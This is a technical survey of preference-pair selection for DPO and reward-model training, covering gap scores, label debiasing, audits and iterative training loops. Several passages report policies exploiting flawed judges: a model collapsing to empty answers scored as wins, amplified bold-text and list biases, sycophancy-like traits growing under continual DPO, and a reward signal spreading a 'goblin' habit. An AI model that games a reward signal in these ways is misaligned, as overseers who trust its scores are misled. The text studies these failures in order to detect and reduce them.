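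The weights already used in preference training mostly serve purposes other than undoing selection bias. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes weighted preference optimisation, a 2024 method that multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a measure of how compatible the pair is with the current policy. This makes an old dataset behave more like fresh responses from that policy. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) starts with similar weights, which correct for the difference between the policy that generated the responses and the one being trained. It then drops them because they are noisy and take a lot of computation to estimate. Neither kind of weight corrects for the score used to select the pairs or for wrong labels.

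Without its weights, the second method scores a pair by taking the difference in an external utility between the two responses and multiplying it by a factor. This factor approaches 1 as an earlier or auxiliary model disagrees more strongly with the preferred response. If a reward model supplied the utility, the score would favour the reward model's confident errors, as M₊ does.

### Correcting many model labels with a few trusted ones

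Removing the reward model's errors takes labels from another source, though not for every pair. Xia and colleagues propose a debiased version of DPO that trains on many pairs labelled by a model and a smaller number labelled by people. The model also labels the human-labelled pairs, so that developers can measure how much its labels distort the loss. The corrected loss is

average loss on the model-labelled pairs − weighted average, over the human-labelled pairs, of (loss with the model's label − loss with the human label).

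If the first average is 0.50, and the human-labelled pairs have an average loss of 0.52 with model labels and 0.62 with human labels, the corrected loss is 0.50 − (0.52 − 0.62) = 0.60.

Where the human and the model agree on a label, the difference between the two losses is zero. Where they disagree, let h be the policy's implicit margin in favour of the response that the model preferred. The loss is −log σ(h) under the model's label and −log σ(−h) under the human's, and the first minus the second is −h. Subtracting this difference adds h, multiplied by the weight, to the corrected loss, so training lowers h and moves the policy towards the human choice. In ordinary DPO, the gradient on a pair shrinks as the policy learns it, but the derivative of this added term with respect to h is constant. A handful of human labels could therefore move the policy a long way on those pairs. The paper's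 theory rules out extreme cases by assuming bounded rewards.

Xia and colleagues also bound how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. The part of the bound that depends on the number of human labels, n, is proportional to (ν/n)^(1/4), where ν is the rate at which the model and people disagree. If ν is halved, the same bound requires half as many human labels. Halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stronger assumptions.

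In their experiments, the researchers gave the labelling models known biases: one favoured the response listed first, another favoured longer summaries, and a third favoured text that it was itself likely to write. These models agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, a fifth of the data had trusted labels. The debiased methods outperformed training on a plain mixture of both kinds of label and came close to training with trusted labels for all the data. But the trusted labels came from a sentiment classifier for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. The results show that the method can recover a chosen target from biased labels, but not how well it handles the noise and disagreement of real annotators.

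This method's weights correct for differences in which model wrote the responses, not for how pairs were selected. If developers collected human labels only on pairs with large gaps, the second term would measure the reward model's distortion of those pairs and apply it to the whole collection. To correct for selection, they would need to give every pair a known, non-zero probability of being chosen for human labelling and divide each labelled pair's contribution by that probability.

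Other results show why model labels need this kind of correction. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between language models. The paper therefore filters the model's labels with a classifier trained to predict where the two will agree. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) generates labels with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Human judges compared DPO models trained on these labels with models trained on the original 50,000 labels from HH-RLHF. The models trained on probe labels lost 61% of the comparisons for Gemma and 65% for Llama. Against models trained on random labels, the Gemma model trained on probe labels won 42% of comparisons and lost 28%, while the Llama model won and lost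 equally often.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, combine the label correction with selection weights. Their method ranks language models from human votes on a platform that uses earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next. A language model acting as judge predicts the human preference on a large set of prompts without votes. Wherever a person has voted, the method adds the difference between the vote's contribution and the judge's, divided by the probability that the platform chose that pair of models. A further weight reduces the judge's influence if its predictions are poor. With enough data, the ranking estimates are at least as precise as those from human votes alone, and in synthetic experiments the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. Sargent and colleagues also prove that some random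 comparisons must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

### Auditing the reward model with a random sample

Corrective weights are most dependable for measuring a model that is no longer being trained. The measurement isn't affected by overfitting to the selected pairs or by the corrective weights losing their effect over a long training run. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for evaluation, where it adds little overhead and usually helps. In preference training, the obvious use is an audit. People label a sample of pairs, and developers count how often the reward model's rankings differ from those labels.

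Suppose people label 400 pairs drawn at random from the collection, and the reward model is wrong on 15% of them. The 95% confidence interval is

15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 15% ± 3.5 points.

This holds whether the collection has 10,000 pairs or ten million, since the interval's width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the collection's size. But a random sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate in a small selected set. If the developers train on a tenth of the collection, only about 40 of the 400 audited pairs will be among those selected. With a true error rate of 32% in the selected pairs, the interval would be about ±14 points.

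They can divide the labels differently, as long as they know each pair's chance of being in the audit. The table uses the error rates from the earlier example.

| How people's 400 labels are spread | Whole collection (15% wrong) | Selected set (32% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| At random over the collection | ±3.5 points | ±14 points |
| 200 in the selected set, 200 outside it | ±4.3 points | ±6.5 points |
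| All in the selected set | no estimate | ±4.6 points |

An even split makes the estimate for the collection slightly less precise and the estimate for the selected set much more precise. It also requires weights, because half of the audited pairs come from the selected set, which is only a tenth of the collection. Each of these pairs needs a weight of 0.2, and each of the others a weight of 1.8. Without the weights, the estimate of the reward model's overall error rate would be about 23% instead of 15%. The audit in the last row has the same problem as top-k selection. It can't include pairs outside the selected set, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of the collection.

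A developer who suspects a particular bias can spread the labels in the same way. To check whether a reward model overrates bulleted lists, people could label 200 list pairs and 200 others. The developer could then compare how often the reward model wrongly prefers the list with how often it wrongly prefers the paragraph. Labeling only the pairs on which the models disagree most may find more errors per label, but it doesn't measure the error rate on the rest.

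Researchers can pool results from several audits. Yan and colleagues show how to combine two samples that used different selection probabilities by treating them as one sample from a mixture. For example, a pair with a large gap might have a 2% chance of entering a random audit and a 50% chance of entering a later audit of large gaps, with equally many candidate pairs in each. With separate weights, the pair would count 50 times if it came from the first audit and twice if it came from the second. In the mixture, its average chance is 26%, so it gets a weight of about 3.8 whichever audit it came from. The pooled estimate is still unbiased, and it varies less because no large-gap pair has an extreme weight.

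People make mistakes as well, so disagreement with them overstates the reward model's error rate. If annotators randomly reverse 10% of their labels, a reward model that is wrong on 15% of pairs will disagree with them on

0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 22%.

Developers can estimate the annotators' random error by having several people label the same pairs independently, and then solve for the true rate. This doesn't correct for biases that the annotators share with the reward model.

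## What experiments with selected preference pairs found

Experiments on preference data selection support different conclusions about which pairs to keep and whether selection helps at all. Results that seem to conflict often come from experiments with different selection rules, label sources or judges. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a policy on the pairs with the highest M₊, the score most likely to select reward model errors, so the evidence about large gaps is indirect.

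### Active selection against random pairs

Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs works better than drawing them at random. They used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Each run lasted 625 steps and used either the harmlessness or helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, or UltraFeedback. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The judges were a weak reward model built on DeBERTa (a small language model), a stronger reward model called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5.

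The active rule favours uncertain (high-entropy) prompts and pairs with large absolute implicit margins. After training, the judge from the same run compared the policy's answers with those the policy gave before DPO.

Active selection brought no consistent gain. Across 27 combinations of dataset, policy and judge, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. In one of these combinations, which tested harmlessness, a small Qwen model won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively selected ones. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9, because the policy had to generate and score extra candidates.

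Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own responses are varied and relevant enough that it learns well from randomly chosen pairs. They tested only one rule for actively selecting pairs, and they don't know whether the result holds for much larger models.

The experiment tests gap selection only indirectly, because the active rule ignores the explicit margin. Suppose the policy prefers response A by 3. If the judge also prefers A by 3, the gap is zero. If the judge prefers B by 1, the label favours B and the gap is 1 − (−3) = 4. The active rule treats these two pairs alike, while M₊ would select only the second. The results therefore provide little evidence about how many of a judge's errors a gap score would select.

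### Rising win rates and falling accuracy

Oh and colleagues also tracked the policies' average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With DeBERTa as judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Some answers were unrelated to the prompt. For example, when asked what naphthalene does, one policy produced a statement that an election had not been rigged.

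In a run that trained Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. Beaver evidently scored an empty response above the original policy's answer in most comparisons.

Active selection did prevent some collapses. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa when trained on random pairs. With selected pairs, it gained 0.1 points with Beaver and lost 0.4 with DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable for fragile models, even though it doesn't make training more efficient.

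The protection did not extend to UltraFeedback. With Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points whether pairs were selected randomly or actively. A Llama model with DeBERTa as judge gained 1.1 points from random pairs but lost 9.4 from actively selected ones. Of all 27 combinations, six lost more than 9 points on average with random selection, and three did with active selection.

Each average covers only three runs, and most of the large losses have standard deviations of 14 to 19 points. If one run lost 30 points and the other two didn't change, the average loss would be 10 points and the standard deviation about 17. A few collapsed runs could therefore account for the whole difference between the two kinds of selection.

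### Easy and hard pairs with an oracle reward model

If a policy trained on hard pairs does badly, the pairs may be too difficult or their labels may be wrong. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues separate these explanations by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. A pair is easy if the oracle scores its two responses far apart and hard if it scores them close together.

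Training on easier pairs consistently gave better results than training on harder ones, especially for smaller models. This held for reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often gave results as good as or better than training on the full dataset. The oracle's ranking is correct by definition, so wrong labels cannot explain the advantage of easy pairs.

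The advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy, which is closer to what developers face. Noise should cause more wrong labels among hard pairs. In the earlier example, the true margin has a standard deviation of 2 and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1. About 40% of labels are wrong in the fifth of pairs with the smallest explicit margins, compared with about 0.1% in the fifth with the largest.

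This study is the closest available control for label error, but it supports selecting pairs by explicit margin, not by gap. Its definition of difficulty doesn't involve the policy, so the results don't show whether the policy would learn more from pairs with large gaps than from easy pairs.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also supports choosing pairs with large margins. It shows mathematically that the loss measured on a sample is closer to its expected value when reward differences are large and consistent. In experiments, filtering for such pairs improved reward models, and the conclusion also held for DPO.

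By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking for labels on near-ties, and its selection methods produced more accurate reward models than existing methods did. The disagreement may be partly due to who labels the pairs. These methods are designed for human labellers, whose answers on near-ties can add information the reward model lacks. If the reward model labels a near-tie itself, the label adds no outside information and is often wrong.

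Difficulty can also mean how often a model fails at a task. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) measured it by sampling several answers from the base model, and found that GRPO gained most from the hardest examples, with improvements of up to 47%. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt it always answers correctly. This finding doesn't contradict the oracle results, because a task the model usually fails can still have one answer that is clearly better than another.

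### Pairs beyond the model's capacity

Gao, Li and colleagues (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025) argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them makes it worse. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and computed its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with different splits and averaged each pair's loss over three models that had not been trained on it.

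Ranking pairs by lowest DPO loss is nearly the same as ranking them by largest signed implicit margin. The hardest pairs are those whose labels disagree most strongly with the predictions of a model trained on similar data. M₊ also favours these hard pairs.

Four models with seven to nine billion parameters improved when they trained on easy pairs and got worse when training reached the hardest ones. Shuffling the easy pairs gave about the same result as presenting them in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. Gao and colleagues used this finding to build Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Compared with DPO on all the data, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model.

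To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped. But this test could detect label errors only if they were very common. If 40% of the labels in the hard group were wrong, reversing every label in the group would make 60% wrong, so performance should drop even though many of the original labels were wrong.

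Another test corrected only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than leaving out the hard pairs did. This result is better evidence that difficulty itself matters, but the test would miss any errors that ArmoRM shares with the original labels. The decline was also steeper on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the smaller and cleaner dataset, so both difficulty and wrong labels may contribute.

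Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs. On the smaller dataset, a model with three billion parameters did best when trained on 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with 81%. If label errors were the only problem, the extra pairs probably wouldn't help a larger model. But ArmoRM judged these comparisons, so the larger models may partly have been learning what ArmoRM rewards.

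### Selecting the smallest implicit margins

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends nearly the opposite rule, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins. It tests the rule on SHP, which has human labels, and on three datasets with synthetic labels. The table gives the trained policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

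| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selection rule beat random selection on every dataset, but only by about one point. Much of the saving therefore comes from using less data, regardless of which pairs are kept. On the Skywork dataset, training on a random tenth of the pairs gave better results than training on all of them. Scoring the pairs and training on the selected tenth took 83 minutes there, while training on all of them took 126 minutes.

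The paper also reports how reward models trained on the selected pairs did on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs in several categories. Their overall accuracy was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than that of models trained on random pairs. In the reasoning category, however, they did worse than the random-pair models on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, their reasoning accuracy was 61%, compared with 63% for models trained on a random tenth of the pairs and 84% for models trained on all of them. The selected set may have contained too few pairs useful for learning to judge reasoning, a form of sampling bias that the overall score partly hides.

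The paper compares its rule with the one from Gao and colleagues at the same 10% budget. On length-controlled win rate, the easy pairs their rule selected did no better than random pairs on any of the four datasets. This does not strongly contradict Gao and colleagues, who recommend keeping about half of the data and also found that training on only the easiest pairs gives poor results.

The findings on the lowest-margin pairs still conflict. Gao and colleagues found these pairs harmful. Zhang and colleagues found the same for pairs with the lowest influence, which also tended to have low signed margins. Yet a tenth of the data chosen from the low-margin end was slightly better than a random tenth, possibly because the small-margin rule takes its margins from a separate model, so the pairs it ranks lowest are not necessarily the hardest for the policy being trained. The share of wrong labels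 among the selected pairs may also have differed, but neither study counted wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues developed a score meant to avoid both extremes. It combines the implicit margin with the difference between a pair's loss under the current policy and its loss under a second model trained on validation data. Training on the 50% to 64% of pairs selected with this score improved win rates by an average of 13.6% over training on all the pairs.

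### Which rejected response to use

When a policy generates many responses to a prompt, developers often pair the one that the reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest, which gives the largest possible explicit margin. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by generating between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, scoring them with ArmoRM and training on the resulting pairs. Generating more responses mostly brought no improvement or made the trained models worse.

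To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and kept seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and the five with scores closest to the mean (μ), μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, which produced 84 policies. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for pairs that include the highest-scoring response.

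| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| Near μ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

Pairs of two high-scoring responses did worst. For all four models, rejecting a response that scored about two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ) worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one. If scores are normally distributed, about 2% of responses score below that point, so the rejected response would be roughly the fifth-lowest of 200.

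Xiao and colleagues suspect that overfitting is why the lowest-scoring response makes a poor rejected response, because pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. A policy may quickly learn to avoid a very poor response and gain little else from the pair. Reward model error could also explain the problem, since the most extreme of 200 scores probably exaggerates how bad the response is. But the highest score should be exaggerated too, and using the highest-scoring response did no obvious harm. With the rejected response near μ − 2σ, the Llama instruct model reached 48.1% when the preferred response had the highest score and 48.2% when it was near μ + 2σ.

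Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all those generated as the preferred one. With 400 responses per prompt, this rule gave the Llama instruct model a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% from pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The rule also worked with a different reward model, but they warn that an inaccurate reward model can make the results worse or more biased.

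### Comparing the studies

The table sets these four studies beside the experiments with M_AP that Huang and colleagues ran on existing data.

| Study | Pairs selected | Label source | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, then large absolute implicit margins | Reward models or GPT-5 | Same as label source | No consistent gain over random pairs |
| Gao and colleagues | Low loss, meaning large signed implicit margins | Existing labels | GPT-4, and ArmoRM in the analyses | Better than all pairs |
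| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Lowest signed implicit margins | Existing human or synthetic labels | GPT-4o | About one point better than random pairs |
| Xiao and colleagues | Highest score paired with one near μ − 2σ | Mainly ArmoRM | GPT-4 | Better than highest paired with lowest |
| Huang and colleagues | Large explicit and small implicit margins (M_AP) | Mainly ArmoRM | GPT-4 | 2.5 to 6.2 points better than random pairs |

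The baselines also differ. A random tenth of the Skywork data beat the full dataset, so beating the full dataset doesn't show that a selection rule chose good pairs. A random subset of the same size is a fairer baseline.

Studies favouring large explicit margins and studies favouring small implicit ones can both be right, since a pair can have a large margin under the reward model and a small one under the policy. M_AP is designed to select such pairs. None of the results suggests that a policy benefits from pairs whose labels it strongly contradicts just because the reward model is confident in those labels. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that training on pairs the policy strongly contradicts can hurt it, though their selection rule did not use a reward model's scores.

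### When the judge shares the reward model's errors

All the judges in the table are models, and a judge with the same bias as the reward model can rate a policy as improved when training has made it worse. Suppose that training on a reward model's labels has taught a policy to write bulleted lists where the original policy wrote paragraphs. A careful person prefers the list in 40% of these cases. A judge that overrates lists prefers the list in those cases and in half of the others, so the measured win rate is 40% + 30% = 70%.

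A shared bias can also reverse the ranking of two selection rules. Suppose the policy switches to lists on 10% of prompts after training on randomly selected pairs, and on 30% after training on pairs selected by a gap score, which picks more list pairs. On all other prompts, the trained policy wins half the time.

| Selection | Win rate with a careful judge | Win rate with a judge that overrates lists |
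|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 52% |
| Gap score | 47% | 56% |

Both rules lowered the policy's scores from the careful judge and raised its scores from the biased judge. The gap score had the larger effect in both cases. A benchmark that uses a biased judge can therefore rank a selection rule higher because the rule spreads the bias more effectively.

The empty responses from Gemma-2B are an extreme case. Beaver's labels trained the policy to write nothing, and Beaver then scored the empty responses as wins. Developers can catch such a collapse by reading a few responses or running a benchmark with fixed answers. Smaller biases are harder to catch this way, because a policy trained to flatter its users may still answer science questions as accurately as before.

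Using a different model as judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing up to half of the labels. When half are reversed at random, the labels carry no information about which response is better, yet the reward model's scores still rose with response length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. Two reward models trained separately on poor labels could therefore both favour long answers, and their agreement would not show that long answers are better. Length-controlled win rates reduce this bias but not others, such as a preference for lists or flattery.

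The same experiments show that a reward model's test accuracy can fail to reveal bad labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a DeBERTa reward model, and reversing 33% did the same for a larger model based on Gemma, but accuracy at ranking pairs fell much less. A selection score that uses the margin could therefore become unreliable before test accuracy shows a problem.

### Error rates inside the selected set

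None of the studies in the comparison used human labels to measure how often the reward model was wrong within the selected set. Huang and colleagues came closest by using GPT-4 to check 1,000 selected pairs for each of two scores, but GPT-4 may make the same mistakes as ArmoRM.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studies a different selection problem but does include human labels. The researchers had a language model label pairs from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and trained a reward model on these labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model supported each label and compared the labels with existing human ones. Agreement was high at the top of the ranking and fell towards the bottom, where the reward model gave the label little support or contradicted it.

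This supports the idea that disagreement between two models indicates wrong labels in real data, not only in data where researchers have reversed labels on purpose. The language model labeled the pairs and the reward model checked them, whereas in gap selection the reward model usually labels them and the policy checks them. The pairs at the bottom of the ranking are therefore similar to those that M₊ would put first. But Xu and colleagues used the ranking to find labels to correct, so their results don't give an error rate for a set selected by gap.

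The audit described earlier, with 400 human labels split between selected and unselected pairs, would be enough to measure that rate.

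## What happens when selection is repeated

Developers often run preference training in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new responses, a reward model or a person labels them, a score selects some of the pairs, and the policy trains on those pairs. This training changes the margins that decide the next selection. The gap that got a mislabelled pair selected shrinks as the policy learns the wrong label.

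### One wrong label through the loop

In this invented example, one response is a bulleted list and the other is a paragraph. A careful person would prefer the paragraph by 1, and so does the policy. The reward model overrates the list by 4, so it scores the list 3 higher than the paragraph. Measured in favour of the list, the explicit margin is 3 and the implicit margin is −1, a gap of 4. Suppose this gap is large enough for the pair to be selected, and each round of training closes half of the remaining gap.

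| | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

After one round, both models prefer the list. After three, the policy appears to have learned the pair, although the reward model still overrates the list by 4. The table would look the same if the list really were better by 3, so the margins alone can't show whether the policy has learned a correct preference or the reward model's error.

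Selecting by M_AP, which penalises pairs on which the policy has a strong preference, may only delay the problem. Suppose that on another prompt the reward model prefers the list by 3 and the policy correctly prefers the paragraph by 3. M_AP is 0, which keeps the pair out. But training on other list pairs over several rounds can make the policy favour lists in general. Once its margin on this pair falls to zero, M_AP is 3, and the pair may be selected.

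*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) followed three language models through real DPO training on HH-RLHF. Implicit margins rose steadily, but before overfitting began, the models corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs they had initially ranked wrongly. The paper ranks responses by their probability, while the implicit margin measures movement away from the reference model. The gap on the pair, which serves as a warning sign, could therefore close while the policy still writes the paragraph more often than the list.

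### When the reward model stays fixed

If the reward model never changes, its error persists, and the reference model determines how far the policy follows it. With the original model as the reference in every round, the best policy's implicit margin equals the explicit margin, so the push towards the list stops at 3. Some developers instead make the latest policy the new reference at the start of each round. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so each round applies that factor again. After k rounds,

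π_k(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y) / β),

where π_0 is the original model. Measured against that model, the implicit margin on the pair is 3 after one round, 6 after two and 9 after three. With β at 1, each round multiplies the odds of the list over the paragraph by e³, or about 20. The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum, which short training runs won't do. But it shows how an unchanging error in the reward model can become a growing one in the policy. Changing the reference also resets every implicit margin to zero, so the gap returns to 3 and the pair can be selected again, however much the policy has already learned from it.

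Theoretical work on similar loops reaches compatible results. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model retrained on samples chosen by reward converges to the outputs with the highest reward, while the variance of the reward collapses. If the reward ranks the wrong outputs highest, the model converges to those. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model can still align with its users if the rewards used for curation correlate positively with the users' true rewards, but it is vulnerable if the correlation is negative. A reward model that overrates lists could correlate positively with users' true rewards over a whole collection, but not on prompts where a list is the worse answer.

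Noisy labels can also do more damage when training is repeated. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) ran three rounds of DPO with different levels of label noise. Without added noise, the policy's score rose from 58.2 after the first round to 63.9 after the third. At a noise level of 0.7, it fell from 49.2 to 42.8.

Huang and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed when they repeated their rewritten-prompt experiment over several rounds. In each round, the latest policy rewrote the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and generated new responses, ArmoRM labelled the responses, and the policy trained again with the new pairs that M_AP ranked highest. In the comparison runs, the extra pairs came from ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, either the same 10,000 or additional ones. Llama's scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rose with each round, and the M_AP version scored higher than both comparisons throughout.

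The researchers checked ArmoRM's labels against GPT-4 for only one selection from an existing dataset, and did not track its error rate from round to round. The benchmark scores can't replace checks in each round, because GPT-4 judges the benchmarks and shares at least one bias with ArmoRM. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses with a particular kind of formatting, removed it and had preference models compare the two versions. ArmoRM preferred the version with bold text 98% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 89.5% of the time, though ArmoRM was almost neutral about lists (50.5%). The rising scores could therefore reflect better answers, more bold text or both.

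### How optimisation exploits a format bias

Very little data is enough to give a reward model such a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs that contained the format under study, then added pairs of responses that differed only in that format, with the formatted one labelled as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of a response.

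| Share of biased pairs added | Bold | List |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is only a few hundred pairs. These pairs were unusually effective because only the format could explain the label, whereas ordinary pairs also differ in content. The result still suggests a risk in repeatedly retraining the reward model on selected pairs, because selection can change the data by far more than 0.70%. In the earlier worked example, selecting the largest gaps raised the share of list pairs from 10% to 26%.

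Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then tested whether policies would exploit a reward model with both biases. They trained one Llama policy on 60,000 prompts in a single round of DPO. They trained another on the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with new responses and a new reference model each time. After its first round, the second policy used bold text and lists about as often as the first did after all 60,000 prompts, and its use of both then rose further. Both methods used the same number of reward model queries, so the difference came from repeating the training and not from extra labels. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also ended up more biased than the single-round one.

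Length can grow in the same way. *AIPO* (2024) found that iterative DPO on a policy's own responses made them longer and less informative.

Developers can reduce a known format bias at its source. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list, they lost 57% of the data, and the reward model became less accurate on other pairs. They also tried splitting the reward into one part for quality and another for format, and penalising any correlation between the quality part and the amount of formatting. The best version of this method reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to about 55% with almost no loss of accuracy, but it requires developers to know which format to count.

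### Restarting from the initial model

Repeated training does not strengthen every tendency a model has. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". They then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score had risen by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

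When each new model only imitated its predecessor's chat responses, most traits stayed level or faded. A few were amplified, but this usually did not recur when selected settings were rerun. Amplification appeared in 43 of the 170 repeat runs that reused the original model with the trait, and in only 1 of the 170 that retrained that model. When the models learned from generated documents instead, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs.

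In continual DPO, by contrast, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as though users always liked the newest version best. Each cycle trained the latest model further and used it as the reference. The lucky trait and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, grew strongly across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment (here, a tendency to give risky financial advice) barely changed. Most of the models still scored fairly high on coherence, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. A provider that checked only for coherence could therefore miss the change.

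Restarting each cycle from the initial model removed nearly all of this amplification. The one exception was a run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores stopped rising after the second cycle. The formula for π_k suggests that restarting helps because each cycle takes only one step from the initial model, while continual training adds each step to the last. But restarting also made the initial model the reference again, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered more. Roe and colleagues also worked at a small scale. Their DPO runs used a four-billion-parameter model and mostly 160 or fewer pairs per cycle, though one test of restarting used 600.

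A restart undoes the drift in the policy but leaves the reward model and the data unchanged. If the reward model still overrates lists, the restarted policy will drift toward them again. Errors can also pass to new models through saved outputs, as happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

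The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and many mentions of goblins ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Users and employees noticed because goblins are conspicuous, but a slight preference for bold text could spread the same way without anyone noticing.

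### When the policy supplies its own labels

Some developers use one model as both policy and reward model. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the policy writes five responses to each prompt, ranks them by its own implicit rewards and trains on the best and the worst. The explicit and implicit margins are then identical, so the gap between them is zero for every pair and can't reveal any error. The labels also match the policy's existing preferences, so if it mistakenly favours a list by 0.5, it labels the list as better and DPO pushes the margin higher. The error grows unless training on other pairs offsets this.

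The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Policy and label source | Before preference training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, external reward model | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, own labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, external reward model | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

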